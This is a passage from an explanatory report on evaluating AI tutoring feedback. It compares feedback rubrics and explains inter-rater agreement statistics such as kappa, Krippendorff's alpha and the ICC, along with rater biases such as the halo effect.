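Giving a rubric's criteria different numbers of levels may be an advantage. In *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) studied a state writing test in Western Australia. Each year about 200 markers scored stories by some 87,000 pupils on nine criteria, most of which had the same range. The totals bunched around 9, 18 and 27 because so many pupils got nearly all 1s, 2s or 3s.

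The researchers first suspected a halo effect, in which a marker's general impression of a story affects every score, but the pattern persisted in a trial where a different person marked each criterion. They then found overlaps in the wording of the criteria. One criterion rewarded two or more events in sequence and another rewarded two or more connected ideas, so a pupil who earned one almost automatically earned the other. Removing such overlaps helped only a little.

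Finally, the test's developers compared about 100 sample stories and gave each criterion as many levels as they could tell apart, such as seven for vocabulary and three for paragraphing. The bunching disappeared and did not return over the next three years. The developers had also changed some of the criteria, so the number of levels may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the result suggests that some seemingly careless grading comes from the grid that graders have to fill in.

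### How one team built its rubric

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process of building a rubric that grades feedback. The feedback was for students in an introductory Python course who had read a few lines of code and explained in plain English what the code did. For code that compares two numbers and prints them, a good answer is "prints two given numbers in numerical order". Retelling the code line by line is not enough. Because the feedback was for a first attempt, it was supposed to nudge students towards the answer without giving it away.

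Some of the criteria came from problems that two of the researchers found and grouped in feedback written by language models running on their own computers. The team added ideas from interviews with instructors and from research on learning. Hattie and Timperley, for example, argue in a review that feedback should tell students how they are doing and where to go next. The team turned the first part into two criteria, acknowledging what the student got right and identifying what they got wrong, and the second part into a criterion called guidance. The criterion for concealing the answer came from research on when hints work better than corrections, and the one for conversationality came from experiments in which students learned more from text that addressed them as "you".

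The finished rubric has three levels for each criterion, shortened here:

| Criterion | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledgment | Names something important that the student got right | Offers vague praise, such as "Good job" | Ignores what is right or praises what is wrong |
| Identification | States a critical error clearly | Only implies the error, or picks a minor one | Misses the error or marks something correct as wrong |
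| Guidance | Gives specific advice that is very likely to help | Gives vague or partly bad advice | Gives no advice or misleading advice |
| Concealment | Reveals nothing the student doesn't already understand | Reveals part of the answer | Gives the answer, the exact missing piece or a wrong answer |
| Conversationality | Speaks to the student briefly and naturally | Includes lists, greetings or small typos | Doesn't address the student, or is too long or confusing |

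The team had first considered four levels, from 0 to 3, but found that they couldn't distinguish that many reliably.

Three of the researchers then calibrated their scoring in three rounds. In each round, they separately scored 20 pieces of feedback, ten by teaching assistants and ten by OpenAI's model o1, then met to settle disagreements and refine the rubric. Some of the final wording seems to come from these meetings. For instance, feedback that proposes something correct in place of something wrong counts as stating the error explicitly. After the third round, the three separately scored the remaining feedback and took the median of their scores. They never knew whether a person or the model had written a piece.

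The design has two weaknesses that another study could easily avoid. First, the reported agreement covers all 360 pieces of feedback, including the 60 from calibration, when the rubric was still changing. It would be better to calibrate on answers that are left out of the results. Second, the team finalised the rubric after the teaching assistants had written their feedback but before o1 wrote its own. The teaching assistants were warned only against giving the correct solution. The prompt for o1 also ruled out revealing parts of the answer beyond what the student already understood, which is almost word for word the rubric's requirement for full marks on concealment.

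When the researchers used the rubric, they found that the difference between 0 and 1 was much larger than the difference between 1 and 2, and they considered feedback unacceptable if it got a 0 on any criterion. Nearly all the feedback got a 2 for conversationality, which they had included because small, older models sometimes wrote incoherent feedback or addressed the wrong person. Newer models rarely do, so the researchers suggest that this criterion could be dropped. Any rubric built around the faults of current models will probably need similar cuts within a few years.

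### Full marks for guidance, none for concealment

Under this rubric, a response that gives away the whole answer can earn 2 points for guidance and 0 for concealment. This is deliberate, because the description of full marks for guidance includes revealing a correct answer or walking through it.

The published examples show how guidance and concealment can conflict. One student had described the number-printing code line by line. One piece of feedback urged the student to think at a higher level, then added in brackets that the function always prints the smaller number first. It scored 2 for guidance and 0 for concealment. Another began "Super close!" and questioned the student's use of the word "input", which wasn't the real problem. It scored 0 for guidance and 2 for concealment, since a misleading hint doesn't reveal the answer. Both pieces of feedback scored 5 out of 10 in total.

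Feedback can do well on both. A third piece of feedback on the same answer advised the student to summarise the code's overall effect instead of restating each line, and it got full marks on all five criteria. But writing such a hint takes more skill than revealing the answer or being vague.

Chen and colleagues note that concealment matters less, or even becomes a fault, once a student has failed several times. Keeping the two scores separate would let someone studying third attempts give concealment less weight without regrading the feedback.

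A single score for helpfulness would hide a difference that Maurya and colleagues found in their tutoring study. Their graders judged replies to pupils who had made mistakes in mathematics. GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B earned the best label for guidance on 76% and 77% of their replies, but GPT-4 revealed the answer in 47% of its replies and Llama in only 19%. Both models are old now, but any model that explains well by solving the problem for the pupil would also score well on guidance while revealing the answer.

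### Partial credit and "not applicable"

Maurya and colleagues labelled most qualities "yes", "to some extent" or "no". For guidance, "to some extent" covers advice that is incomplete, partly wrong or entirely wrong, and "no" means that the tutor gave none. A completely wrong explanation therefore ranks above a reply that only asks the pupil to try again. That order seems wrong for a 14-year-old. The rule had a limited effect in this study because the main results count only replies that got the best label, but it would matter if someone converted the labels into points.

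In the rubric by Chen, Haldar and colleagues, misleading advice gets 0, the same as no advice. The physics rubric applies the same principle to usefulness. A stricter system would add points for what is right and subtract points for errors, so a wrong explanation could score lower than no explanation. Chen, Han and colleagues describe one such rubric, SedarEval, which imitates how people mark exams. All of these rules are defensible for some purpose, but graders need to know which one applies before they grade an answer like A.

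Sometimes a criterion doesn't apply. If a student's answer is entirely wrong, the feedback has nothing correct to acknowledge. The Python rubric's definition of acknowledgment includes the words "when applicable", but the rubric has no "not applicable" option, and none of the three levels fits feedback that rightly offers no praise. If such feedback gets a 2 on every other criterion, it scores 8 out of 10 when the grader enters a 0 for acknowledgment and 8 out of 8 when the grader leaves the criterion out.

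A "not applicable" option fixes this, but some graders will also choose it when they are unsure. A separate "can't judge" option distinguishes the two cases. In the physics study, "not applicable" for learner fit would mean that the question didn't describe a learner. "Can't judge" for technical accuracy would mean that the teacher didn't know enough mechanics, and the researchers should then find someone who does.

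### What each rubric leaves out

Maurya and colleagues built the MRBench benchmark using their taxonomy of eight dimensions. Four concern the substance of the help: whether the tutor recognises the mistake, locates it, reveals the answer and gives guidance. The others are actionability (whether the pupil knows what to do next), coherence with what the pupil has written, tone, and whether the reply sounds human.

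Some of these are closely related, but the researchers told their graders to treat each one as independent. They justify this with the reply "24 × 10 = ?", which gives the pupil something to do but no guidance on how to do it. Graders may still fail to score two qualities separately despite the instruction, so the test with damaged answers would be worth running on this taxonomy.

This taxonomy has no separate dimension for technical accuracy, so a false statement counts against a reply only where it affects the guidance or where the reply says the mistake is. It also has no dimension for whether a reply suits the learner. A reply could be coherent, correct and encouraging but use words that the pupil doesn't know. None of the four graders in the pilot thought that a dimension was missing, but they were computer science graduates and the study didn't require teaching experience, so teachers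 might have noticed a gap that they missed.

In 2025, the Center for Assessment, an American testing organisation, published Yu and Evans's *Ten Criteria for Evaluating the Quality, Relevance and Usability of Generative AI*, a list for educators choosing AI feedback tools. Five of the criteria concern the feedback itself: accuracy, alignment with curriculum standards, clarity, specificity and prioritisation (concentrating on a few important points). The other five concern the tool and include student privacy and whether teachers can edit feedback before students see it.

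Yu and Evans suggest using the list as a rubric, but its questions have no scoring levels, so two schools could answer the same question about the same tool differently. The list also has no criterion for the tone of the feedback. Its criterion for specific feedback combines two goals that can conflict, giving enough detail and not revealing the answer, because the feedback should "guide—not do—the work". A teacher therefore has no rule for scoring very specific feedback that solves the whole problem.

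| Quality | Physics rubric | Chen and colleagues | Maurya and colleagues | Yu and Evans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual correctness | Own criterion | Spread over several criteria | Spread over several criteria | Own criterion |
| Suitability for the learner's level | Own criterion | Slight, within acknowledgment and guidance | Missing | Within clarity |
| Not giving away the answer | Within learner fit, as amount of help | Own criterion | Own criterion | Within specificity |
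| Tone | Missing | Within conversationality | Own criterion | Missing |
| Fit with the curriculum | Missing | Missing | Missing | Own criterion |

Some of the gaps are reasonable. Chen, Haldar and colleagues left out a reminder of the learning goal because the goal of their questions never changed, though they think essay feedback might need one. MRBench is designed for replies to pupils who have made a mistake, so its first two dimensions wouldn't apply to a pupil who simply asks why the balls land together.

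The researchers could add tone to the physics rubric from one list and curriculum fit from another, but the rubric would soon be very long. The one in Google's arena study had 25 items. Each new criterion takes up teachers' time and may overlap with an existing one. Before adding a criterion, the researchers could try to write two answers that differ only on that criterion. If they can't, it probably repeats an old one. For tone this is easy, because they can just put "As you should know by now" in front of Answer B.

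## How is agreement between graders measured, and what does disagreement mean?

Even with a careful rubric, two teachers will give some answers different scores. To measure how often, researchers have several people grade the same answers and report an agreement statistic. The same scores can show very poor agreement on one statistic and perfect agreement on another.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

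Percent agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same score. With more than two graders, researchers calculate the share of pairs of graders who agree. If the three physics teachers give Answer A a 5, a 5 and a 2 for technical accuracy, one of the three pairs agrees, so percent agreement for that answer is 33%.

Some agreement is luck. Suppose two of the teachers read 100 answers about falling balls and say whether each one gives the correct reason. They agree on 90, but if both had tossed coins, they would still have agreed on about 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

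κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreements, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each teacher says yes. Kappa is 1 when the teachers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

The same 90% can produce very different kappas:

| | Both say yes | Both say no | Only teacher 1 says yes | Only teacher 2 says yes | Kappa |
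| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly mixed answers | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Mostly good answers | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | −0.05 |

If two teachers agree on 90% of an evenly mixed set of answers, and each says yes half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. If they agree on 90% of a mostly good set, and each says yes 95% of the time, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05.

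The negative value is reasonable even though the two teachers agree on 90 answers out of 100, because each rejected five answers and they rejected none in common. If the study is meant to catch wrong explanations, these scores provide no evidence that the teachers can do it.

Some researchers adjust kappa when most scores fall in one category. *Diagnostic Performances of an Occupational Burnout Detection Method Designed for Healthcare Professionals*, for example, uses a version called Byrt's kappa. For yes/no scores this equals 2p_o − 1, so it is 0.80 for both rows of the table. This is percent agreement on a different scale, and it hides the problem. Reporting agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately is more informative. For the mostly good answers, agreement is 95% on "yes" (180 of the 190 times a teacher said yes, the other did too) and 0% on "no".

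A better remedy is to include more bad answers, such as ones with deliberate mistakes. Without them, agreement can look poor simply because nearly all the answers get the same rating. This happened with two criteria in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), where teachers marked feedback as insufficient at most twice per batch and agreement was low.

Cohen's kappa works for only two graders. With more, researchers can calculate it for each pair and take the average, or use Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic. *Reliability and Validity of Six Selected Observational Methods for Risk Assessment* averages the pairwise kappas for ergonomists' ratings.

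### Giving credit for near misses

Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa fixes this by counting larger differences more heavily:

κ_w = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

With linear weights, a two-point difference counts twice as much as a one-point difference. With quadratic weights, it counts four times as much.

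Chen and colleagues' rubric for feedback on Python exercises has three levels per criterion. They report quadratic weighted kappas for each pair of their three raters, and the ranges below cover all three pairs.

| Criterion | Same score | Two points apart | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledgment | 71–78% | 14–21% | 0.52–0.61 |
| Identification | 67–72% | 6–7% | 0.44–0.46 |
| Guidance | 79–83% | 4–5% | 0.52–0.60 |
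| Concealment | 77–80% | 3–5% | 0.67–0.75 |
| Conversationality | 92–94% | Under 1% | 0.24–0.46 |

Conversationality has the highest percent agreement and the lowest kappas, because nearly all the feedback got the full 2 points. The raters had few chances to show they could recognise a bad tone.

Raters 1 and 2 gave the same score more often than any other pair, yet their kappa was the lowest, at 0.238. Raters 1 and 3 agreed slightly less often, but their kappa was 0.457. Chen and colleagues attribute such gaps to a few extra one-point disagreements, but that doesn't explain this one. Raters 1 and 2 differed by one point on about 20 of the 360 pieces of feedback and by two points on 2, compared with about 24 and 1 for raters 1 and 3. With quadratic weights, both pairs come to 28 (20 + 4 × 2 and 24 + 4 × 1), so their observed disagreement was the same. Kappa also depends on how much disagreement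 is expected by chance, which was higher for raters 1 and 3, and this accounts for the whole gap. It implies that rater 3 gave more low scores than rater 2 did.

On acknowledgment, all three pairs of raters differed by two points more often than by one, a pattern that a single agreement statistic would miss. In the two-point disagreements, one rater saw specific, deserved praise where the other saw either no praise or praise for something wrong.

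### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Pairwise kappas are awkward when each teacher grades only some of the answers. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of graders and any pattern of missing scores:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between scores for the same answer, and D_e is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole study. Researchers choose how to measure the distance between two scores, so alpha works for unordered categories, ordered levels and ordinary numbers. Alpha does not solve the problem of lopsided scores. For the two teachers with the mostly good answers, it is also about −0.05.

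The intraclass correlation, or ICC, treats scores as numbers and splits their variation into parts:

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_graders + V_error)

V_answers is the variance from real differences between answers, V_graders is the variance from some graders being stricter than others, and V_error is the remaining variance. This version measures absolute agreement. A second version measures consistency and leaves out V_graders, so a strict teacher doesn't lower its value.

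The measured agreement between two graders can depend heavily on the statistic used. If one teacher scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 for expressiveness, and a stricter colleague scores the same answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, their scores are perfectly correlated even though they never give an answer the same score.

| Statistic | Value | When it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percent agreement | 0% | Any scores, alongside another statistic |
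| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | Two graders, categories with no order |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 | Two graders, ordered levels |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 | The same, when large differences matter much more than small ones |
| Krippendorff's alpha, for numbers | 0.71 | Any number of graders, with or without missing scores |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 | Numerical scores, when the score itself matters |
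| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | Numerical scores, when only the order of the answers matters |

The teachers agree perfectly about which answer is best, which may be all the researchers want to know. But if an answer needs a 4 to go into a textbook, the teachers disagree about whether one of the four answers qualifies, and the consistency figure would be misleading.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating every single-grader version of the ICC instead of choosing one in advance. If the values are nearly equal, no grader is systematically stricter than the others. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, as it is here, some graders are systematically stricter than others.

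Like the consistency ICC, an ordinary correlation doesn't detect whether one grader scores every answer higher or lower than another by a constant amount. *Characteristics of hand and machine-assigned scores to college students' answers* (2008) reports an average correlation of 0.85 between four trained readers, who mostly used a checklist of 40 yes/no items. Their average scores were also close, from 11.3 to 12.2, but the correlation alone couldn't have shown this. It would still be 0.85 if one reader had taken five points off every answer.

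### Why three graders are better than one

When several teachers grade an answer independently, their random errors partly cancel out. One teacher may overlook a good example and another may be too generous, but the real quality of the answer affects all of their scores. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of k graders will be if a single grader's reliability is r:

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

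For example, Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, report an ICC of 0.605 for one reader's total score and 0.821 for the average of three. The formula gives the same result:

3 × 0.605 / (1 + 2 × 0.605) = 0.821

A value of 0.605 means that 60.5% of the variance in scores comes from real differences between essays and 39.5% from the readers. Averaging three readers' scores divides the readers' part by three, to 13.2%, and doesn't change the part from real differences. Real differences then make up 60.5 / (60.5 + 13.2), or 82.1%, of the variance in the averaged scores.

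Researchers can also use the formula to decide how many graders to hire. To reach a reliability of 0.80, they need about 4 × (1 − r) / r graders, where r is the reliability of a single teacher's scores. If r is 0.5 in a pilot, four teachers are enough, but if it is 0.2, the study needs 16.

The higher figure applies only to scores averaged over that many graders. Suppose three teachers grade a shared sample of 30 answers and then split the other 300 between them. Each of those 300 scores comes from one person, so the single-grader figure is the right one to report.

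With enough graders, the average score from almost any panel looks reliable. *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment* reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) for one group of 265 people who rated the accuracy of information. It was 0.31 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average of all the raters. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the 0.99 might think the raters agreed.

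The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so it overstates the benefit of averaging when teachers share a misconception.

### Cronbach's alpha is something else

Some reports give Cronbach's alpha as evidence that their scores are reliable. Despite the name, it is not a version of Krippendorff's alpha. Researchers usually calculate it across the criteria of a rubric, and it shows whether people who score high on one criterion also score high on the others. For k criteria,

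α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the criteria's variances / variance of the total score)

If one physics teacher gives Answer B a 5 on all four criteria, another gives it a 3 on all four, and a third gives it a 1 on all four, Cronbach's alpha across the criteria is 1, its maximum, even though the teachers disagree on every criterion.

Lumbantoruan, Sinaga and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Institutional Information Chatbot Responses Using a Preliminary Human-Scored Analytic Rubric*, had 75 students rate a chatbot that answers questions about their institution. They report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.699 across 42 questions and say they did not measure agreement between raters. The scores suggest that agreement may have been low on some questions. For one question on relevance, 22 students gave the chatbot 1 point, 23 gave it 2, 14 gave it 3 and 16 gave it 4. However, each student used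 the chatbot separately, so they may have scored different responses. To measure agreement, the researchers would have had to show every student the same responses.

Cronbach's alpha, when calculated across graders instead of criteria, shows whether graders rank essays similarly, not whether they give the same scores. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) reject it as a measure of agreement between graders for this reason in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*. Alpha also rises with the number of graders, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

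### Where 0.80 comes from

Many researchers treat 0.80 as the minimum acceptable level of agreement. This threshold comes partly from Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the agreement measure alpha for content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories. Jurenka and colleagues point out that Krippendorff discusses 0.80 as a possible threshold but doesn't recommend it for every study.

The verbal labels for these statistics are also conventions, and none of the scales described here was designed for teachers grading a language model. A kappa of 0.76 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, though they themselves called its divisions arbitrary. The same kappa is "moderate" on McHugh's stricter scale, which *Observational Review and Analysis of Concussion* uses for videos of rugby matches. An ICC of 0.76 is "excellent" on Cicchetti's scale, which *A Reliable Method to Assess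 Keel Bone Fractures in Laying Hens* uses. It is "good" on Koo and Li's scale, which *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* prefers.

How much agreement a study needs depends on what the scores are for. If a teacher's score is typically off by one point at random, that error could easily change a school's decision about whether to show one answer to a class. But if researchers compare two models using 400 graded answers from each, the random errors shift each model's average by only about 0.05 points. An agreement of 0.4 might therefore be enough for the comparison but useless for the school. A large sample does not cancel out consistent differences between teachers, though, such as one teacher's preference for short answers.

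### Two panels with very different agreement

In 2024, Jurenka and colleagues had 62 education experts rate 992 replies from Google's experimental tutor, for a total of 66,604 ratings. For each reply, the experts judged whether the tutor should make each of nine teaching moves, such as explaining a concept or pointing out a mistake, and then whether it did. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.359 overall.

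In *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), two English writing tutors scored essays on four criteria. On the 24 essays that both tutors read, alpha was 0.80 for content, 0.82 for organisation, 0.85 for vocabulary and 0.87 for language use. It was 0.96 for the total score, probably because errors on separate criteria partly cancel out when the scores are added.

Google's experts may have disagreed for several reasons other than carelessness or poor selection. One is the task. The tutors were grading essays that people had written and revised, which is close to their normal work, whereas Google's experts had to judge what a tutor should have done at one moment in somebody else's lesson. Google's figures for separate teaching moves suggest that the task affects agreement a great deal. The table shows alpha for two AI tutors that Google tested, its specially trained one and ordinary Gemini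 1.0.

| Teaching move | Specially trained tutor | Gemini 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promotes engagement | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Explains concepts | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Identifies successes | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Guides student | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Speaks encouragingly | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Identifies mistakes | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Inspires interest | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Identifies goal | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Monitors motivation | 0.02 | −0.04 |

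The experts agreed fairly well about whether a tutor explained a concept and hardly at all about whether it monitored a student's motivation. Ranking the teaching moves by agreement gives almost the same order for both tutors, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Carelessness would presumably have lowered agreement on every move. The lowest values could partly reflect lopsided scores, where most responses get the same rating, but they also belong to the moves that are hardest to see in a written chat.

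Graders in other studies also agreed more when describing a text than when judging its quality. In one study, cited by Chen and colleagues, two experts recorded whether feedback was positive or negative about each part of an assignment or did not mention it, and their kappa was above 0.8. In another, two people used a rubric to score the quality of 50 tutor replies, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.15.

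Training is a weaker explanation in this case. The writing tutors had only a short online briefing, while Google's instructions described each teaching move in detail, with good and bad examples. More intensive training may still help. After training their four graders, Maurya and colleagues had pairs of them label the same 40 dialogues. The average kappa was 0.71, higher than anything Google's education experts achieved. But the two studies also used different labels, so training may not be the reason.

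All of these statistics also depend on how much the answers vary in quality, because they compare the graders' errors with the differences between answers. Suppose the graders' errors have a variance of 0.5. If the answers vary widely in quality, with a variance of 2, the ICC is 2 / 2.5 = 0.80. If the answers are all similar, with a variance of 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33, even though the graders are just as careful. The essays in Bai and colleagues' study came from 48 students who had revised them with varying amounts of help. Each of Google's figures covers the replies of a single model, which were probably more alike. As models improve and their answers become harder to tell apart, agreement may well fall for this reason alone.

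Finally, the panels differed in size and make-up. Adding graders doesn't automatically lower Krippendorff's alpha, but a large panel is likely to include people with more varied standards. The two writing tutors worked at the same university centre and may have shared habits. By contrast, Bannò and colleagues analyse scores from 80 trained raters with various jobs and first languages, who graded 140 English essays, mostly by learners. Alpha was between 0.17 and 0.28 on the ten criteria and 0.30 for the overall score. So graders don't always agree closely on essays, although these raters also used a much finer scale, from 0 to 10 in half points.

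Bannò and colleagues then kept only the 12 raters whose scores fitted a statistical model acceptably on every criterion. Alpha rose to between 0.41 and 0.58. Some of that increase comes from measuring agreement on the same essays they had used to choose the raters. To show that the 12 were better graders, they would have needed to measure agreement on new essays.

With only two graders and 24 essays, chance can also affect the measured agreement a lot. The 95% confidence interval for the writing tutors' agreement on content runs from 0.55 to 0.95, so the same tutors' agreement might easily have fallen below the 0.80 mark on another 24 essays.

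Google's lower agreement is therefore not good evidence that its experts were worse graders, but it does mean that a single expert's rating is unreliable. Google used the majority vote of at least three experts for each reply. The Spearman-Brown formula, only a rough guide for votes, gives a reliability of about 0.63 for three experts and implies that reaching 0.80 would have taken eight.

### Is disagreement an error?

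Some disagreements occur because one grader made a mistake. Answer A contains a false claim about gravity, so if one physics teacher gives it a 5 for technical accuracy and another gives it a 2, the 5 is wrong.

Many other disagreements come from gaps in the rubric. In *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* (2024), qualified teachers marked pupils' short answers in science and history as correct or incorrect. They agreed 87% of the time (a kappa of 0.75). When they disagreed, the pupil had typically got part of the answer right but left out something important or added something irrelevant or wrong. A rule about how complete an answer must be would probably settle many of these cases.

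*ICLE++* (2026), a study of essay scoring, describes two more gaps that led graders to disagree. Graders could give half points, and they disagreed about how to score an essay that wasn't quite good enough for a 3. After discussing it, they agreed to give the nearest score. When a criterion had several components, some graders gave a high score to an essay that met one of them, while others required all of them. The two groups disagreed because they applied different rules, not because either was careless or had an unusual view of good writing.

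But a better rubric can't remove every disagreement, because teachers hold different views about teaching. One teacher gives Answer B a 5 for usefulness because a pupil can learn the whole explanation from it. Another gives it a 3 because pupils remember an explanation better if they work out the last step themselves. Both have read the answer correctly, and both might be right if one teaches pupils who give up easily and the other teaches pupils who enjoy a puzzle.

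The graders in *ICLE++* generally agreed on whether an essay was well organised. They found it harder to agree on whether its ideas were coherent, and the study suggests that this judgement depends partly on the grader's background. Google's experts may have had similar difficulty agreeing when grading motivation, since good teachers differ on how often to check a student's mood.

If graders disagree because they have different views of teaching, higher agreement isn't always better. Researchers could raise agreement by hiring teachers from one school, or by training everyone to prefer explanations that leave the last step to the pupil. The scores would then be more reliable, but they would reflect only one view of teaching, and readers might not realise it.

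### How to tell the difference

The most direct test of whether disagreement is noise is to have teachers grade some of the answers again a few weeks later, in a new order and without seeing their old scores. Suppose each physics teacher's new scores match their old ones with a weighted kappa of 0.45, while the kappa between teachers is 0.40. The teachers disagree with themselves almost as much as with one another, so most of the disagreement is noise. If their new scores instead match their old ones with a kappa of 0.85, and the kappa between teachers is still 0.40, the differences between teachers are stable.

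A stable difference isn't necessarily legitimate, because a teacher can repeat a mistake or misread the rubric the same way each time. Teachers may also remember their earlier scores, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

Written reasons help to separate these cases. The researchers can ask each teacher for one sentence per score before anyone sees the other scores. Suppose the three teachers give Answer B a 5, a 3 and a 2 for learner fit:

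- "Clear and short. My class could read this alone."
- "Fine, but we don't cover mass until next term."
- "Should mention air resistance."

The teacher who gave the 3 has a different class in mind. The teacher who gave the 2 made a mistake, because Answer B does mention air resistance and the point belongs under technical accuracy anyway.

Reasons can also reveal disagreement behind identical scores. Two teachers might both give an answer a 3 for usefulness, one because it explains too much and the other because it explains too little. No agreement statistic would detect this. Writing reasons takes time, so it makes sense to ask for them on only a random sample of answers. Asking only the teachers whose scores stand out would tell them that they are in the minority and might make them defensive.

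Discussion can also show whether a disagreement came from an error, as long as the teachers have already recorded their own scores. If someone points to the false sentence in Answer A and a colleague says "I missed that", it was an error. If they talk for ten minutes about how much help a pupil should get and nobody changes their mind, it probably wasn't an error. People also give in to be polite or because a colleague is more senior, so each teacher should write down a new score privately afterwards.

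It is then worth having everyone grade a fresh set of answers alone. If they agree more than before, the discussion has made the rubric clearer. If not, they may only have compromised on the answers they discussed. Chen and colleagues' raters had mostly modest kappas even after three rounds of practice and discussion, as the earlier table shows.

When teachers disagree about learner fit, researchers can run an even simpler test by adding a sentence to the instructions, such as "This class has already studied mass", and having the teachers grade similar answers again. If their scores move closer together, the teachers had been picturing different classes.

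### Median, consensus or the full spread

Researchers must decide how to combine scores that still differ. Chen and colleagues took the median of three raters' scores, and Google used a majority vote. Both methods keep one careless grader from distorting a result, so they work well when most disagreement is random error.

Medians and means work badly when the minority is right. If two teachers miss the mistake in Answer A and give it a 5 for technical accuracy, while the third notices it and gives a 2, the median is 5 and the mean is 4, which isn't much better. When scores for technical accuracy differ by two points or more, the researchers should check the answer against the reference solution, because most of the graders can be wrong about the physics.

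The median can also be a score that no teacher gave. Suppose a fourth teacher joins the study, and the four teachers give a new answer 1, 1, 5 and 5 for learner fit. The median and the mean are both 3, which the rubric describes as an answer the learner can follow with a teacher's help. But two of the teachers think their pupils could read the answer alone, and the other two think theirs couldn't follow it at all.

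Consensus scores, which graders agree on after discussion, are useful for questions with a right answer and for examples used to train new graders. They are less suitable for questions about teaching style, where the most persuasive grader may decide the score. Researchers can't calculate agreement from consensus scores, so they also need to keep the scores graders gave before the discussion. *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?*, for example, reports how often teachers agreed before tie-breaking votes settled their differences.

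When teachers have good reasons to differ, it seems best to report the full spread, for example "two of four teachers would give this to their class; the other two said that their pupils haven't studied mass". A developer could act on that by having the model ask what the class has covered, but could do little with an average of 3. A spread doesn't rank models neatly, but researchers who need a ranking can still calculate an average and publish each teacher's scores next to it, so that readers can check whether the ranking would change with a different panel.

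## What besides the quality of an answer moves its grade?

A vivid style can raise an answer's score for technical accuracy, a tired teacher may grade more harshly at the end of the day, and some teachers are consistently strict. Agreement statistics detect only some of these effects, because they miss any that all the graders share.

### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression, or their view of one criterion, influences the other scores. *Procedures in employment psychology* gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.58 with ratings of leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. Intelligence may well help a leader, but it has little to do with physique, so the judge had probably formed one opinion of each cadet and let it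 influence every rating.

Similarly, a physics teacher who enjoys Answer A might give it a 4 for technical accuracy instead of a 2. Conversely, a teacher who spots the false claim might give the lively prose only a 3.

Halo is hard to measure because good qualities often occur together. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examined the scores that trained human raters gave to several traits of the same student essays. The raw scores for different traits had correlations of 0.54 to 0.74. To allow for real links between the traits, Sunkavalli removed the part of each score that the essay's overall quality, the trait's difficulty and the rater's severity could explain. If the remaining parts of a rater's scores still correlate across traits, that suggests halo.

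The correlation between leftovers was at most 0.07 on one set of essays and was 0.26 on another. Sunkavalli then added language models' scores for the same essays to the calculation. The two human raters' figures rose to 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and to 0.53 and 0.59 on the second, although their scores had not changed. With only two raters, the calculation probably counts part of each rater's general impression as essay quality. A panel of three teachers has nearly the same problem, so a low halo figure from such a panel is weak evidence that the halo effect is small.

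The usual remedy for halo is for teachers to grade every answer on one criterion, such as expressiveness, before grading any on the next, such as technical accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has model judges work through a rubric this way, partly because of the evidence of halo in people. Sunkavalli tested the remedy on six cheap models. Scoring each criterion in a separate request reduced halo in five of them and roughly halved the median, from 0.31 to 0.16.

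Teachers may benefit less than language models from scoring each criterion in a separate round. A language model starts each request with no memory of the last one, but a teacher who scored Answer A for expressiveness an hour ago will still remember how it read. Shuffling the answers between rounds and leaving a day between them should help. Scoring 60 answers on four criteria this way takes 240 readings instead of 60. If that is too many, a separate round for technical accuracy alone seems the best use of the teachers' time, because a charming style does the most harm when it affects accuracy scores.

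If a different teacher scored each criterion, a teacher's score on one criterion could not influence their score on another. But in Humphry and Heldsinger's trial, using separate markers did not remove the suspicious pattern in pupils' scores, which is a reason to check the rubric before blaming the graders.

### Length, fluency and confidence

Fluent, confident writing can make an answer seem more correct than it is. Answer A says that gravity pulls on both balls "with exactly the same force". If it said "I think gravity pulls on both balls with about the same force, but I'm not sure", the physics would be just as wrong, but a teacher would be more likely to check it.

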